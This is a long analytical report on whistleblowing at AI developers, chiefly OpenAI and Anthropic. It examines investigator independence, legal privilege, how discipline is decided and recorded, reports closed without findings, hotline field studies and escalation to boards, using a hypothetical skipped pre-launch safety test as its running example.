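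The figure is a rough measure because it combines full and partial fixes and comes from an assessment that AIWI called preliminary. AIWI also credits OpenAI with new deadlines without noting that they belong to the misconduct procedure, and so may not help someone with a safety concern. It counts the safety category as an improvement because the old policy left people unsure what would trigger an independent investigation. The category does make this clearer, but under it an accidental breach will not lead to an investigation.

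AIWI also found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to several things that it says California's SB 53 requires:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation
- quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors
- an annual notice to staff about their rights
- a separate route for complaints about senior leaders

If the law covers the researcher's report, either company would have to give her an update by mid-July. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might already do these things in practice, but worried that staff could not tell from the policy what to expect.

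OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before the recommendations arrived. That may well be true, in which case the overlap between the recommendations and the revision is weak evidence of AIWI's influence. According to Transformer, another company responded to AIWI's wider campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

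### Independence, privilege and appeals

Most of the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025 described their investigators as independent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. In the institute's survey a few months earlier, xAI had said that investigations needed management's permission. Its policy is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI changed its rules or only its answer.

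An investigator can be free to start an investigation without being independent at the end of it. At OpenAI the investigator reports to a manager "for alignment on outcome", which could mean anything from consultation to approval. Managers have to be involved at some point, because they usually carry out the discipline and know the person's record. But a launch team's manager may have wanted the launch to go ahead on time. The policy requires the company to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns the report, but not again before the findings reach a manager.

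Independence is harder in technical cases. Few people can judge whether a missing cyberattack test left too little information for a launch decision, and many of them may work alongside the team that made the decision. In the same survey, OpenAI said that its investigators could consult the company's own AI experts while shielding the details of a case. Google DeepMind selected the option of a budget for outside AI experts, but OpenAI did not. AIWI could not tell whether the experts in OpenAI's new safety track would come from inside or outside the company.

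The National Whistleblower Center notes that a company's lawyers have no duty to pass a whistleblower's complaint to the government. OpenAI's compliance team now oversees reports, but legal staff can still lead an investigation.

The lawyers' involvement can also affect who sees the findings. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client secret when their purpose is legal advice, and here the client is the company. If the researcher later sued for retaliation, OpenAI might withhold notes and conclusions that its lawyers had prepared. It could not use privilege to hide the underlying facts, such as whether the test ran, but she might still struggle to prove what managers knew about her report, and when. AIWI criticised the policy for not promising that the company would not claim privilege over its handling of reports. Few companies would readily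 promise this, since privilege also lets them ask their lawyers frank questions about how serious a problem is.

The dispute over the wiki incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a lawyer's role. The Next Web reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The discussions that would confirm or refute this are probably privileged.

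OpenAI's policy does not mention any way to appeal a finding, or a decision to treat a report as a business matter. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had a documented procedure for investigating claims of retaliation. The survey option it chose lists appeal rights as a feature of such a procedure, but these would apply to retaliation claims, not to disputes over safety findings. After their dismissal, the three OpenAI researchers addressed an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that colleagues were "left guessing where the line is", and called for well-defined internal procedures.

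### Are safety disputes judgement calls?

OpenAI argues that evaluating a safety concern can require a lot of context and that people acting in good faith will disagree, which is true of many disputes. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by what it calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Anthropic similarly wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If two researchers interpret the same results differently, an investigator has no rule for deciding between them.

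OpenAI's review also sensibly covers whether a decision was made with sufficient information. A decision that relied on a test nobody ran arguably was not, so a careful reviewer should notice the problem and escalate it. The reviewer may also be able to compare the decision with the company's records, because OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning.

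The argument is much weaker for the first item on OpenAI's list of safety concerns, noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. Launch records and a few interviews should establish whether a test ran, though what a missed test means for the model's safety is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's policy treats both questions as one concern and sends them to a process that need not produce a finding on either. OpenAI could instead have an investigator establish what happened, without presuming that anyone was at fault, and then leave the risk assessment to technical experts. Its incident teams already look for root causes in roughly this way when a model goes wrong.

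A formal inquiry into every departure from a long technical document could be brief when the lapse is minor. Finding out that an evaluation was three days late, as at Anthropic, takes very little investigating, and the published policy already lets investigators match their effort to the seriousness of the allegation in misconduct cases. OpenAI might still object that such a rule would waste time and make staff defensive, and applying it to a three-day delay would look silly. But having no finding does more harm when the lapse is serious. If the review concludes that the right people were involved, the researcher may learn only that it has ended, and the record may never state whether the test ran.

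## How disciplinary outcomes are decided and recorded

When an investigation finds that someone broke a rule, the company has to decide what to do about that person. It usually records the decision in both the compliance team's case and the person's personnel file. Different people can read each, and the two records may describe the same event quite differently.

Suppose that OpenAI treats the researcher's report of the skipped cyberattack test as misconduct. The investigator finds that the launch manager marked the test as complete, knowing that nobody had run it, and the company gives him a written warning. A thorough record would contain five entries:

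| Entry | Content in this example | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Substantiated: the manager knowingly recorded a test that never ran | Investigation report |
| Measure | Written warning | Letter to the manager |
| Approval | Who agreed to the warning, and when | Case record, or emails with human resources |
| Personnel file entry | Copy of the letter | The manager's personnel file |
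| Case code | "Substantiated", with the outcome "Discipline" | Case-management software |

The letter might mention only "inaccurate launch records", because human resources wants to protect the researcher's identity. The manager's next boss could then read the file without learning that a safety test was missing. A year-end count of the codes would include the case but not show which model it concerned. Only the investigation report connects the warning to the test, and few people can open it.

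### Who agrees on the measure

At OpenAI, the investigator and a manager agree on the disciplinary measure. The company also considers whether to improve the policies or processes involved, so the case could lead to a better launch checklist as well as a warning. OpenAI does not explain who decides if the investigator and the manager disagree, or whether anyone records the disagreement. If the investigator thought the launch manager should be dismissed and his boss preferred a warning, the case record might include only the warning. An auditor checking whether the company is lenient with valued staff would need to see both opinions.

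The firm that supplies a contractor may have its own code of conduct, and it would normally decide whether to warn or dismiss the contractor. OpenAI can end the contractor's engagement, but the personnel file belongs to the supplier. A contractor could therefore lose an assignment over an allegation without either company having a full account of why.

When someone alleges a breach of Anthropic's RSP, the company documents the report and the findings. A finding can be about the company, with no individual at fault, as with the late evaluations it disclosed in 2024, so the record may describe the lapse well but contain no disciplinary outcome. The published policy covers only RSP breaches, as AIWI noted, so outsiders cannot tell who approves a dismissal for harassment or fraud.

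### Outcome categories

Companies that use case-management software usually choose an outcome code from a fixed list. The lists differ, and they matter because the code is often the only part of a case included in summaries for senior management.

ISO distinguishes *corrective action* from punishment. Corrective action removes the cause of a failure so that the failure does not happen again. In the example, it might be a rule that the launch system will not accept a test as complete without its results. *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a summary of the guidelines by the British hotline provider Safecall, lists remediation, disciplinary measures, process improvements and referral to the authorities as possible responses. A company should also document the outcome and give the reporter appropriate feedback.

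NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* classifies findings separately from the company's response. A company can find an allegation substantiated, partially substantiated or unsubstantiated, or close it for insufficient information. Each substantiated report then has one of seven outcomes: discipline, separation (the person leaves the company), training, policy review or change, referral, no action, or other.

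The same word can mean different things in different systems. Safecall uses "referral" for sending a matter to outside authorities, while NAVEX warns that a referred case may just have moved to another department without being resolved. "Separation" can presumably cover a negotiated exit as well as a dismissal.

The code assigned to a report's subject also affects what a later reader can find. None of NAVEX's 24 risk types is specific to AI. A skipped model test might be coded as "Product Quality and Safety", which covers products that are unsafe for their intended use, or as "Other". NAVEX's published statistics also count only the main issue in each case. If the researcher had reported both the missing test and a threat against the engineer who first asked about it, the totals would include only one of them.

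The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors questions to ask when they assess a company under criminal investigation, but it does not prescribe a list of disciplinary outcomes. Prosecutors consider whether the company has clear disciplinary procedures, applies them consistently and matches the discipline to the violation. They may also look at whether it tracks how many allegations it substantiates, and whether discipline is consistent across ranks, countries and departments.

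AI companies have no general duty to follow this guidance, but ignoring it could count against them if prosecutors investigated them. According to *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department's 2026 policy still calls for companies that want to avoid prosecution to discipline their employees, keep business records and analyse the root causes of misconduct.

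### Consistent penalties and written reasons

The list of misconduct in OpenAI's published policy includes fraud, harassment, leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels. The policy does not rank these by seriousness or set a disciplinary measure for any of them. Retaliation may lead to discipline "up to and including termination", so any lesser measure is also possible. OpenAI's employee handbooks may contain more detail, but they are not part of the policy.

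Some employers state more explicitly which disciplinary measures staff can contest. Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, divides its measures into formal and informal ones. Written warnings, suspensions and dismissals are formal, and employees can challenge them through a grievance procedure. Oral counselling is informal and falls outside that procedure, although the laboratory may keep a written summary of the conversation.

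A fixed scale has disadvantages. Two people who skip the same test may deserve different treatment if one hid the omission and the other followed a confusing instruction. Companies in California also have a legal reason to stay vague, because courts there can treat a written discipline procedure as evidence of an implied promise not to dismiss people without good cause. But a company can keep its discretion and still check its decisions afterwards, for example by comparing how it disciplined senior and junior staff for similar breaches. OpenAI's policy includes no such check.

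The policy also doesn't say whether people who report a breach they took part in will be treated more leniently. Suppose an engineer left the test out on the launch manager's instruction and later reported it. Justice Department prosecutors ask whether a company treats such a person differently from colleagues who were involved and kept quiet. At OpenAI, the engineer would be protected from retaliation for the report, but could not tell from the policy whether the company might still discipline him for his part in the breach.

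Written reasons matter most when the person facing discipline has also raised a concern. ISO's examples of harm to a whistleblower include dismissal, suspension, demotion, disciplinary proceedings and poor performance ratings, which companies also use in ordinary discipline. A dated explanation, written before any dispute begins, is some of the best evidence of whether an action was retaliation or ordinary discipline, and it also protects the company if its reason was genuine. OpenAI promises the subjects of reports a fair process, but not written reasons or access to the case.

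Discipline can also affect pay. Justice Department prosecutors may consider whether a company defers some pay until staff have met its standards, or recovers pay from those responsible for wrongdoing. Senior AI staff earn much of their pay in equity, so withholding or recovering it could be a strong deterrent, but it would need tight rules, given the earlier row over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements.

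### Who learns the outcome

OpenAI promises to tell the reporter about the outcome "as transparently as we can", subject to privacy and legal obligations. The researcher would probably learn that the company had resolved the matter, and perhaps that it had found a violation, but she would be less likely to learn that the launch manager had received a warning. She would still see him at work every day and might reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

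NAVEX notes that in organisations generally, training and warnings are much less visible to colleagues than dismissals, and it advises companies to communicate that they take concerns seriously. Justice Department prosecutors may also ask whether a company has publicised disciplinary actions internally, where appropriate and possible, because this can deter others. An anonymised notice works well in a company with tens of thousands of staff, but on a launch team of six everyone would know whom it described.

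Privacy justifies withholding less than companies may assume. The warning is personal information about the manager, but whether the test was run at the time, whether the company has run it since and what the result was are facts about a model. OpenAI could tell the researcher those facts without mentioning discipline. Its policy neither promises this nor rules it out.

The manager learns his own penalty but may learn little about the reasoning behind it. In California, employment without a fixed term is normally *at will*, which means that either side can end it without giving a reason. The employer still cannot dismiss someone for an unlawful reason, such as prohibited retaliation. It must give a dismissed worker written notice of the dismissal, but the notice does not have to explain why.

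### Access to personnel files in California

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code gives current and former employees the right to inspect and copy personnel records about their performance or about any grievance concerning them. The main rules are:

- The employer has 30 calendar days after a written request, which the two sides can agree to extend to 35.
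- It can charge no more than the actual cost of copying.
- It can black out the names of colleagues who are not supervisors.
- It can withhold letters of reference and records of an investigation into a possible crime.
- The right is suspended while the employee is suing the employer over a personnel matter, when the rules on evidence in lawsuits apply instead.

An employer that does not comply can owe the employee a $750 penalty, which is trivial for an AI company, but a court can also order it to hand over the records. A separate section of the code entitles employees to copies of employment documents they have signed.

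The launch manager could therefore obtain his warning letter. The investigator's report would be harder to get. Although it concerns his performance, a company may keep it in the compliance system and argue that it is not a personnel record. The company may also claim privilege if lawyers led the investigation.

The researcher cannot see the manager's file, because the right covers only a person's own records. She can ask for her own file after the poor review in September, and it should include that review and any earlier ones. Good reviews before the report and a bad one after it would be useful evidence, though they would not prove why her manager's opinion had changed. The compliance team's notes on her report may well be kept outside her file.

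The law gives people access to existing records but does not require employers to write down their reasons for disciplinary decisions. Someone dismissed after an unrecorded conversation could request their complete file and find only a dated notice.

### How often reports end in discipline

No AI developer has published figures on how many reports it substantiates or what happens to the people involved. The largest comparison across industries is NAVEX's, which covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record, and substantiated 44% of allegations. NAVEX counts partially substantiated allegations as substantiated and leaves out those that companies closed for insufficient information, so the share of all allegations that companies upheld was lower.

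Among all substantiated reports, 17.8% ended in separation and 32.7% in lesser discipline. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives figures of 18.2% and 32.8% for organisations headquartered in North America.

A company with 3,000 staff that matched these figures would receive about 50 reports a year. If all of them were allegations that reached a finding, it would substantiate about 22. Around four of those would end with someone leaving, seven with lesser discipline and three with no action. This is only a rough guide, because it combines medians across organisations with shares of all reports. Reporting rates also vary widely, with the middle 80% of organisations receiving between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, or 9 to about 400 reports at a company this size.

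The type of complaint makes a large difference to the outcome:

| Outcome of substantiated reports, 2025 | All | Workplace conduct | Business integrity | Environment, health and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 32.7% | 42.6% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Separation | 17.8% | 19.5% | 9.3% | 13.5% |
| Training | 10.0% | 8.4% | 15.1% | 7.2% |
| Policy change | 7.1% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Referred | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
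| No action | 13.7% | 10.5% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Other | 15.1% | 10.9% | 23.4% | 17.0% |

Among substantiated reports, 62% of those about workplace conduct (including harassment, discrimination and incivility) led to discipline or separation, compared with 34% of those about business integrity (including product safety, bribery and data privacy). Part of the gap is probably reasonable, since a bullying case usually centres on a person's behaviour, while a product fault may come from a bad process. The high rate of "no action" for health and safety is harder to explain, although some companies may have fixed the hazard and recorded "no action" because they disciplined nobody.

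The mix of penalties has changed more than the overall rate of punishment. According to NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025), separation rose from 12.4% of outcomes in 2021 to 20.2% in 2024, then fell in 2025. Discipline and separation together stayed between 48% and 51% throughout. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action on 35.9% of substantiated reports in 2025, compared with 14.2% at those with 100,000 or more.

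In NAVEX's figures, companies substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports, the lowest rate of any type. Many of the reports may be mistaken, since people who have raised a concern can understandably take an ordinary setback for retaliation. The rate may also be low because investigators have to establish a manager's motive, which is much harder than checking whether a test ran. The figures cannot separate the two explanations.

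These benchmarks fit AI companies imperfectly. NAVEX's data come only from customers that received at least ten reports in the year. Retail and health care are the largest industries in the sample, and theft and other misuse of company assets has the highest separation rate, at 41.9%. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, also found that the share of reports substantiated varied widely between companies, so a single median is a poor target.

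A company's reporting rate can depend as much on how it counts reports as on how many people speak up. Organisations that logged reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that counted only hotline and web reports. If OpenAI counted only the reports that reached its compliance team, it would miss the safety concerns that staff raise in ordinary work discussions.

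Publishing outcomes would be harder for a small AI developer than for a retailer. If a developer had four departures a year, a breakdown by type of misconduct could identify the people involved. Combining several years of data would reduce that risk, and publishing the number of reports and the share substantiated would identify almost nobody.

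## Reports closed without an outcome

A company can close a case without deciding whether the report was true, as OpenAI could with the report of the skipped cyberattack test. This can be reasonable when a report contains too little to check or turns out to be a disagreement about strategy. In other cases, it happens because the rules let a handler close the case without a finding.

### Seven ways to end without a finding

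Many concerns end before anyone opens a case. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, where the only record may be a line in someone's meeting notes. Anthropic's description of its forum for sharing concerns doesn't mention anyone assigned to handle posts or any entry recording that they were closed. Ending a concern informally is legitimate if someone answers the question, for example by sending a researcher the results she thought were missing, but it is a failure if nobody answers because everyone in the discussion assumes someone else will.

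A handler may also decide that a report is too vague. OpenAI warns that it "might not be able to investigate further" in such cases. An anonymous message might allege only that someone faked a safety test on a recent model. If the company launched three models that quarter, the handler could still check the launch records for each. The handler can legitimately close the case after asking for details and making whatever checks the message allows, but OpenAI's policy requires neither step.

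Handlers should be equally careful with secondhand reports. Security Magazine published an analysis of more than two million reports in which managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. People may pass on a colleague's story only when they find it convincing, which would explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's compliance team can also end its review of a safety concern by treating it as a business or policy decision "made with appropriate stakeholder involvement". This is legitimate when people disagree about a judgement, such as whether a model that refuses 97% of harmful requests is ready for release, but not when the concern is a factual claim that nobody has checked, such as the missing test.

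Anonymous reporters sometimes stop replying. OpenAI lets them choose whether to answer its questions, and doesn't specify how long a handler must wait before giving up. At the median organisation in NAVEX's 2025 data, 55% of reports were anonymous, and only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system. Some of the others had no reason to return because nobody had asked them anything. A company can legitimately close a report if only the reporter could supply the missing fact, as with a harassment complaint that names nobody. A report of a skipped test is different because the company can check its own logs.

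OpenAI's policy has no rule for reporters who leave the company while their case is open. The company promises to tell reporters when it has resolved an issue, but a message to a work account will not reach someone who has lost access to it. An outside reporting platform can help if former staff can still log in. A reporter's departure might justify closing a complaint about their own shift pattern, but it does not settle whether a test was run or whether a manager who bullied them is now bullying their replacement.

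Referring a report to another team is often sensible, since a compliance officer may know little about network security. But the first team may close its case when it sends the report on, and the second may never open one. In 2025 organisations closed between 15% and 25% of reports within 24 hours, depending on the category. NAVEX warns that some of these cases are still under investigation in another department and only appear closed in the software. A referral justifies closing a case only once the receiving team has reported what it found.

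Finally, a company can launch a model before it has dealt with a report about it. Suppose the researcher had reported the missing test on 25 May, a week before the launch. OpenAI's review covers current and past safety decisions, but has no deadline. If the compliance team first consulted technical experts on 3 June, the model would already have launched, and a handler could close the case as out of date. That would be legitimate if the company had since run the test or withdrawn the model, and had recorded doing so. Otherwise the report would be more urgent than before, because the public would be using the model.

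### Forty closed reports

Suppose a company receives 40 reports in a year and closes all of them. Its investigators substantiate 10, find 12 not substantiated and reach no finding on the other 18.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Substantiation rate, by NAVEX's method | 10 of the 22 with a finding | 45% |
| Substantiated share of all reports | 10 of 40 | 25% |
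| Share with no finding | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The company could truthfully tell its board that it had closed every case and upheld allegations at about the normal rate. The 18 unresolved reports count as closed in the closure rate and are excluded from the substantiation rate.

Closing reports without an outcome also makes the company look quick. If each case with a finding took 40 days and each of the other 18 took five, the average closing time would be about 24 days. Closing more cases without a finding would lower the average further.

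Now suppose a reviewer rereads the 18 files and decides which of them the company could reasonably have closed.

| How the case ended | Reports | Reasonable to close | Needed more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as a business decision | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Referred to another team | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Too vague | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anonymous reporter stopped replying | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reporter left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
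| Overtaken by a launch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The company closed all 40 of the year's reports, although 10 of them needed more work. It may have other unresolved concerns that staff raised only informally and that are not among the 40.

Four measures would bring these cases to light:

- **Age of open cases.** A referred case should count as open until the receiving team reports back. The two stalled referrals might then appear as 200 days old, when the software has them closed after five.
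- **Share with no finding.** The company should break this figure down by the reason for closing, as in the table above.
- **Reopened cases.** A count of zero can mean that the investigations were good or that nobody could ask for another look.
- **Repeat reports.** These are new reports about the same model, team or person as a closed case.

Tracking repeat reports can help a company detect misconduct sooner. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), a study of company hotlines, quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT who found more than seven hotline calls over two years that could have exposed a single theft scheme earlier. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and he estimated that properly investigating the first allegation might have limited the loss to $7,000. The people handling the calls had not communicated with other departments.

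These measures can also go wrong. If managers press handlers to reduce the share of reports closed without a finding, the easiest response is to mark doubtful cases "not substantiated". To prevent this, the company would need to reserve that label for cases where someone checked the evidence and it did not support the allegation, and have an outsider reread a sample of cases.

AIWI found no performance indicators in the 2026 version of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, and no commitment to report regularly on its reporting system to the board, staff or public. OpenAI may still collect such figures privately, since its compliance team is responsible for tracking each concern.

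### How long cases take

Closing times are the only relevant measure with good data across industries. NAVEX counts calendar days from the receipt of a report to its closure. The median rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, and organisations of every size slowed down. Bribery and global trade cases took longest, at 68 days. The median for product quality and safety cases, perhaps the closest category to a skipped model test, rose from 20 days to 36. At 8% of organisations, the median case took 100 days or more.

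NAVEX found that organisations based in North America went from 19 days to 26, but still closed cases considerably faster than those elsewhere.

Slower closing is not necessarily worse. The share of cases closed on the same day fell in every category in 2025, after a spike the year before, so some of the increase in closing time may come from organisations keeping cases open until somebody has dealt with them. NAVEX also suggests heavier workloads, more complex cases and new AI tools whose output people have to check, but its data cannot separate these causes. A useful comparison would need closing times for cases with a finding to be reported separately.

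OpenAI has a 30-day deadline for updating someone who has reported misconduct. A case that took the 2025 median time would close two days before that deadline, but a median product safety case would still be open.

### Feedback rules

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that acknowledgement. The directive defines feedback as information on the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. A company that tells the person only that their case is closed would therefore not meet this requirement.

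The directive does not require a finding. Under its preamble, a company may close a case for lack of evidence or on other grounds, as long as it tells the person who reported. In the example, a European employee could learn that the company had closed her report because the team considered the launch a business decision, and could at least dispute that reason.

According to OpenAI's EU appendix, the law may protect someone who goes to the media after reporting internally or to an authority, if no appropriate action followed within the legal time limits. A company that closes a serious report without explanation may therefore strengthen the whistleblower's right to speak publicly.

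In the United States, SB 53 requires monthly updates on the reports it covers, but updates on most other reports depend on company policy. OpenAI promises to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate". Soltes noted that firms often do not tell people who report concerns what action they took, because of concerns about privacy and litigation.

### Keeping and deleting records

Companies need records of old cases to spot repeat reports and defend themselves against retaliation claims, but data-protection law limits how long they can keep them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. The Whistleblower Directive requires companies to record every report they receive but to store reports no longer than is necessary and proportionate, and it leaves the exact period to national law. Germany generally requires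 deletion three years after a procedure ends but allows longer storage where necessary. Italy sets a maximum of five years after the company communicates the final outcome.

Limits on how long unproven allegations stay on file protect people who were wrongly accused. They also mean that a second report about the same manager, four years later, could appear to be the first.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by separating the facts about a model from the facts about people. After deleting the names, it could still keep an entry recording, for example, that a model launched on 1 June 2026 without its cyberattack test, that staff ran the test on 20 July, and what the result was. On a very small team, such an entry might still identify someone, so the company would have to consider how much detail to keep. It would also have to establish those facts before closing the case.

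California's Labor Code requires employers to keep personnel records for at least three years after an employee leaves, and the state's civil rights law requires them to keep personnel files for at least four years. If someone files a discrimination complaint, the employer must preserve the relevant records until the matter ends. These rules would clearly cover the launch manager's warning letter. It is less clear that they would cover a compliance file with no finding about anyone, so unresolved cases may be the easiest to delete.

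AI developers publish very little about how long they keep reports, so staff may not know how long a closed report will be kept. Staff should keep a dated note of when and how they made the report, but leave out confidential company material, which could expose them to discipline.

### Field tests of company hotlines

The best evidence on how hotlines respond comes from an experiment by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. He drew a random sample of 250 firms from 685 large and medium-sized US companies, and over two months in 2017 sent them four invented inquiries through their web or email reporting channels:

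- a city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and might later influence zoning decisions that affect the company
- a supervisor wants staff to hold back invoices
- a colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally
- a manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, which disadvantages someone who abstains for religious reasons

Soltes spread the inquiries out in random order and checked for a reply about two weeks after each one. He counted an inquiry as closed if the firm had closed it without answering or had sent nothing but an automatic acknowledgement within 14 days. By that measure, firms closed 7.5% of the inquiries about invoices, 11.6% of those about the rally and 11.2% of those about drinking.

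He also checked whether the channels worked. One-fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken web link or an email address that bounced. One firm's address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another firm, an employee used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

The 2018 draft of *Paper Versus Practice* concluded that claims of firms routinely ignoring allegations were overstated, because more than 90% responded in time. The abstract of the published version (Soltes, 2020) instead emphasised that about 10% did not. Both descriptions are fair. A 90% response rate is good, but a worker with a serious concern has no way to know whether her employer is among the firms that don't respond in time.

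Soltes's study measures whether firms read and answer reports, but not whether they investigate them. Most firms asked him for more information, which he never supplied, partly to avoid wasting their time. To the firms, he was an anonymous reporter who stopped replying, and many probably closed his inquiries for that reason.

Firms answered differently even when they had the same facts. On the car park question, 46 firms gave a definite answer without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between allowing the request and refusing it. Two firms sent the question about invoices, which involved possible accounting fraud, to local human resources. Company characteristics such as size explained little of the variation, so Soltes suggested that the individuals or internal processes handling a report might matter more. If that is also true at AI companies, the wording of a policy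 will be a poor predictor of what happens to a particular report.

### Reporting volume and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from a provider of reporting systems, covering more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and to pay less for them.

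*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary by the same researchers, uses data from more than 900 companies to compare firms one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems. The more active firms had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no evidence that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

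They concluded that a large number of reports generally reflects managers' efforts to find problems early. This is plausible, but the study was not a randomized experiment. The more active firms were also older and more profitable, and among large US companies, those with weaker governance tended to use their reporting systems less. Good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a rising number of reports as a sign of trouble. Doing so would give managers a reason to discourage reporting.

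How a company responds to reports also seems to matter. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems where misconduct is punished mildly and hesitantly, as it usually is in practice. According to its abstract, a reporting system might create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. A laboratory cannot reproduce the pressures of a career, so this is weaker evidence about real companies than the two field studies, but the warning fits a company that cites a 100% closure rate.

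### What this means for AI companies

Soltes drew his sample from companies that were publicly listed at the end of 2016, so it could not have included OpenAI or Anthropic. It could have included Google's parent company, Alphabet, or Meta, then called Facebook, but he agreed not to name the firms. None of his four inquiries was technical. A compliance officer can answer a question about a car park without help, but a question about a model evaluation needs an expert, who may be busy with a launch or have worked on the evaluation. I therefore expect slower and less conclusive answers to technical reports, though nobody has tested this.

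Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the risks that worry AI safety staff. A skipped test that happens to harm nobody produces no lawsuit, however dangerous skipping it was. Even if the link that Stubben and Welch found holds at AI companies for harassment, fraud or privacy complaints, it may show little about how those companies handle warnings about a model.

A board could learn more by repeating Soltes's experiment on its own company. It could ask an outside firm to submit a few invented concerns, including a vague one, an anonymous one and a technical one sent a week before a launch, and then read the closing entries. Unlike Soltes, the testers could answer the handlers' questions and follow each case to its end. This would take some of the investigators' time, and the board would have to tell staff afterwards that the reports were tests, so that nobody mistook them for real complaints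 about a colleague.

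## Escalation to senior leaders and the board

Reports reach directors and senior executives only if a rule requires it or the people handling them decide to pass them on. Anthropic has fixed rules for escalating reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), while OpenAI leaves the decision to its staff. California law sets minimum escalation requirements for the largest developers.

### Anthropic's fixed updates

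Anthropic commits to giving its board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, including those it did not substantiate. If it substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must also notify the board promptly. It can then choose whether to inform the public.

Anthropic's rule on quarterly board updates covers unsubstantiated reports, so a handler cannot keep a report from the board by marking it unsubstantiated. Directors could also notice patterns, such as three unsubstantiated reports about the same team in one year. But Anthropic does not specify what an update must contain, so a bare count might satisfy the rule.

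Prompt notice depends on what counts as "material", and the RSP does not settle whether to judge the risk as it looked at launch or as it looked afterwards. Suppose Anthropic had launched the model on 1 June without its cyberattack test, then run the test on 20 July and got a reassuring result. The public would have used the model for seven weeks before anyone knew what the test would show. If Anthropic relied on the later result, it could conclude that the lapse had posed no material risk, and the board might first hear the finding in October instead of mid-August.

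Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, on its Risk Reports. The company publishes these reports every three to six months to assess the dangers its models pose, and the trustees can ask for an outside review of them. However, under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), only the board is guaranteed the noncompliance updates, so the trustees could decide whether to ask for a review without knowing that an employee had reported a breach.

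Staff can also reach the directors without filing a report. Anthropic collects internal feedback on each draft Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must pass that feedback to the board and the Trust. A researcher who commented on a draft that a test never ran might get the directors' attention, although her comment would not open a case. The board and the Trust normally receive the feedback after the two executives have approved the report. In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced the group guaranteed to see a fully unredacted Risk Report, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Those are fair reasons, but fewer people can now spot a false statement.

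### OpenAI's discretion

OpenAI's policy uses "may" at each point where a report could reach the board. A safety concern "may" be taken to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, and the Audit Committee "may" be notified of serious misconduct.

OpenAI's Audit Committee could hear of a serious allegation earlier than Anthropic's board would, because OpenAI notifies the committee when it assigns the report, before anyone has established the facts.

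The two routes can also send similar safety failures to different board committees. A report that somebody forgot the cyberattack test could go to the committee responsible for safety. If somebody skipped the test on purpose, the report would be about misconduct, and the only board committee named in the misconduct procedure is the Audit Committee. Audit committees mainly oversee accounts and internal controls. OpenAI can presumably inform both committees, but its policy includes no instruction to consider doing so.

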